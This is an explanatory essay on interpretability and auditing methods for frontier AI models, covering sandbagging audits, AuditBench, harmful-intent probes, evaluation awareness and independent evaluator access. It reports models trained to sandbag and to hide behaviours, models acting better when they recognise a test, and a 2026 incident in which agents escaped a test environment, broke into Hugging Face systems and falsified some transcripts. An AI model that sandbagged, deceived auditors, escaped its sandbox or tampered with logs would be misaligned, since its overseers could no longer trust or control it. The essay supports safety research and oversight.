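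Auditors who test only a model's outputs can miss deliberate underperformance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), some models had been trained to underperform on tests of their abilities, and they imitated a weaker model so well that auditors couldn't identify them from their answers. Briefly training these models on correct answers restored their full performance, but the same training also improved some ordinary models, so auditors who relied on this method risked false alarms.

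### Internal and behavioural tools compared

Human auditors can't repeat an auditing exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

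The auditor could chat with a model and, in most runs, use an additional tool. The auditor then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each rate in the table comes from 896 runs, 16 per model.

| Additional tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes raw text for the target model to continue | 58.0% |
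| A helper model sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model supplies opening words for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| The auditor sees replies after a change to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the target's inputs and outputs. The five tools that read or changed its activations did worse, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the target. Some targets had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. With the milder form of training against confession, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models and made little difference on the conversation-trained models. With the stronger form, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points on the document-trained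 models and 3.8 points on the conversation-trained models.

Internal tools did help in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a user discussed specific legislation. The auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. With a tool that describes activations in words, it succeeded in 14. But with two of the tools that used a helper model, it succeeded in 15 without access to activations.

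Accurate internal evidence was not always enough. For the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder found a good clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Misleading evidence did more harm. The change meant to increase honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the auditor wasted effort on false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between how a tool performs on its own and how much it helps an auditor the "tool-to-agent gap". A faithfulness score can't measure this gap because it leaves out the person or program using the explanation.

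These success rates are also not enough for a release decision, because they don't include false alarms. The auditor makes ten guesses about every model, so it would do the same for a harmless one. Even if an auditor never raised a false alarm, it would need a much higher detection rate for a finding of nothing to be reassuring. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden behaviour. If an auditor with a 58% detection rate finds nothing, that chance falls to about 4.5%. With a rate of 22.2%, the average across tools on the hardest group of models, it falls only to about 8%.

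Real problems may be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow additional training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so behaviours that emerge more diffusely may be harder to detect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates tools by how much they help one model predict another's behaviour, also describes it as unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 is no longer a strong model, and a better auditor might learn more from the same evidence.

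### A simple probe against a sparse autoencoder

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts (*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*). They compared probes that used autoencoder features to a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. The tests included kinds of prompts missing from the training data.

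The linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and new kinds of prompt. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training data. A probe using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap.

The researchers also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. This probe did worse on new prompts than the probe trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent. A list of readable features can therefore omit information that a monitor needs.

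The linear probe explains less than the features do. It scores harmful intent without showing how the model detects that intent or what the model does with the information, but a score is enough to flag a case. People could read the features, however, which helped the researchers notice a misleading pattern in their own dataset.

This comparison led the team to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority, which was a decision about research rather than about a model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that Google has since deployed probes against misuse in versions of Gemini that the public uses. This is one of the clearest cases of evidence from a model's internals becoming a routine part of oversight.

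Companies are also developing probes for AI agents. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating at a task). The signal could be used to flag cheating even if it plays no part in causing it. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

### Evidence gathered before a release

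Anthropic has used interpretability to assess new models, including to study evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave better as a result. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers identified directions in the model's activations associated with this awareness and suppressed them during tests. According to the model's system card, which reports its safety tests, misaligned behaviour became more common in some of the tests.

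*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses this work as its motivating example. In a talk on the same subject, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda points out that simple steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the activations, worked better here than complex methods.

The experiment gives good evidence that those directions affect behaviour. It gives weaker evidence that they represent a belief about being tested, because suppressing them could also disrupt something else. The result was still relevant to the release decision, because it showed that the model might behave worse in use than in ordinary tests. Anthropic released the model, and the experiment doesn't show whether the decision would have been different without this result.

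For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a newer method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), in which two language models are trained together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

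During the pre-release audit, these descriptions helped researchers diagnose several behaviours and revealed cases in which the model represented the situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the findings with other methods. On an automated benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, auditors using the method outperformed the baselines and could succeed without the model's training data. This was an advantage over the 2025 auditing game, where the successful teams had that data.

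The independent checks matter because training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions. Suppose the first model always wrote "the weather is sunny" when the danger signal in the invented refusal model was active, and the second learned to turn that phrase back into the danger signal. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was false. Both models start as copies of the model under study, so they probably use words in their normal senses at first, but the training objective doesn't guarantee that they will continue to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, which is some evidence against this kind of private code.

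Many developers now monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This is easier than examining the model's internals, but more recent assessments have found that it is becoming less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings are behavioural and don't explain the mechanism, but they give developers a stronger reason to seek internal evidence.

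### Investigating an incident

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the investigators had little evidence from the models' internals. Staff from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and a message board the agents had used.

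The agents had looked for ways to edit or delete these transcripts. METR found successful small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better attempts. It also had no access to the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. METR therefore could not rerun the incident with one component altered.

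Henry found none of the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in METR's 91-page report or in OpenAI's. Their absence makes it unlikely that an examination of the model's activations played an important part in the published conclusions, though someone may still have done one.

According to OpenAI, its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system wasn't running at the time. If that is right, a fairly crude tool could have stopped the incident, and a better explanation of the model might not have been the most urgent need. Chain-of-thought monitoring would be less reliable against agents that learn to falsify what they write, and monitoring activations could help in those cases.

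Anthropic has used interpretability more in its own investigations. Lindsey reports that the company's interpretability team has worked on several recent incidents, including cyberattacks by models on real systems and a case during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Such investigations often depend on finding out what the model was representing when it acted, or which details of the situation influenced it.

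### Should researchers aim for complete understanding?

Researchers disagree about how much of a network they need to explain. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind have given up ambitious reverse-engineering as their main goal. They now choose problems they expect to matter for the safety of advanced AI, and measure progress on tasks that give them empirical feedback. An attractive explanation of the network isn't enough to justify a method that doesn't improve performance on such a task. For example, the researchers who compared probes and autoencoders judged both by how well they detected harmful prompts.

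Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the more ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that a real understanding of the mechanism lets researchers distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is cooperative or only pretending to be. Gao compares this to following a program's steps in a debugger instead of printing a few values and guessing. Understanding general principles may also carry over to future models better than a tool adjusted to current ones.

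On this view, researchers should look for circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. A circuit is sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when researchers ablate everything else, and necessary if the behaviour disappears when they ablate the circuit. The necessity test can reveal a backup route that the sufficiency test would miss, but neither covers prompts that researchers haven't tried.

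To make circuits easier to find, Gao and colleagues trained small transformers in which most weights are zero (*Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, 2025). Each neuron then has only a few connections, and the circuits for simple tasks are small enough for people to follow. These models are less capable than ordinary transformers of the same size. The researchers also found it difficult to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than in the models that companies release.

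Ordinary networks may be easier to understand than researchers had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises recent work by Goodfire on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, and most neurons had a single identifiable role. This supports the ambitious side, since researchers might be able to describe a model's computation in terms of its neurons instead of learning a separate list of features. But large errors on rare inputs can have little effect on average loss, and it is unclear how far the result applies to leading companies' models, whose designs are unpublished.

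Anthropic's team has become more pragmatic. Lindsey writes that it used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research, including on how training generalises. Lindsey justifies the change largely by how urgently safety work needs these tools, so the change is not evidence that complete understanding is impossible.

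The evidence so far favours the pragmatic approach for monitoring, where people can measure a tool's error rates directly. The ambitious approach has a stronger case for release decisions, because a tool that performs well on known problems may still miss a mechanism that nobody has thought to test. But no ambitious method has yet provided the necessary assurance for a large model. Pragmatic methods aren't mature either. As Henry points out, Nanda and colleagues themselves wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents and reason at length. The systems involved in the Hugging Face incident were models of this kind.

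Task-based testing can also count against interpretability as a whole. In *AuditBench*, tools that used only inputs and outputs did best, so a strictly pragmatic auditor would have chosen them.

### Who can act on the evidence

Until recently, most outside evaluators had to rely on what a company chose to tell them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review but did neither. Reviewers in this position can criticise an argument based on interpretability, but they can't repeat the experiments behind it.

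Anthropic has since changed these terms for METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. It also says that evaluators need expertise in how tests can go wrong and should not own shares in the company.

Even when evaluators get greater access, the public may still be unable to check their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted. The same problem could arise with a mechanistic explanation, because a detailed account of how a leading model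 works may also be commercially valuable.

OpenAI has brought in four outside organisations under narrower agreements, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026): Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six of its staff will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, including whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable.

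Goodfire, whose role is the most directly concerned with mechanisms, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the work is mainly for its own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. The arrangement could let OpenAI use internal evidence to change a model while it is still in training, but it gives outsiders little opportunity to judge whether the explanations were accurate.

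Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in December 2026. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought and study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about such models. OpenAI decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Evaluators can only report what they find. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is the recipient most able to act on them, since OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a release over safety concerns.

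The main rules that companies and regulators published in 2025 don't require a mechanistic explanation to reach a particular faithfulness score. This is true of the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities, and of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. A rule requiring, say, 90% faithfulness would also have to specify the prompts, the ablation and the output measure, or a company could choose whichever combination scored highest.
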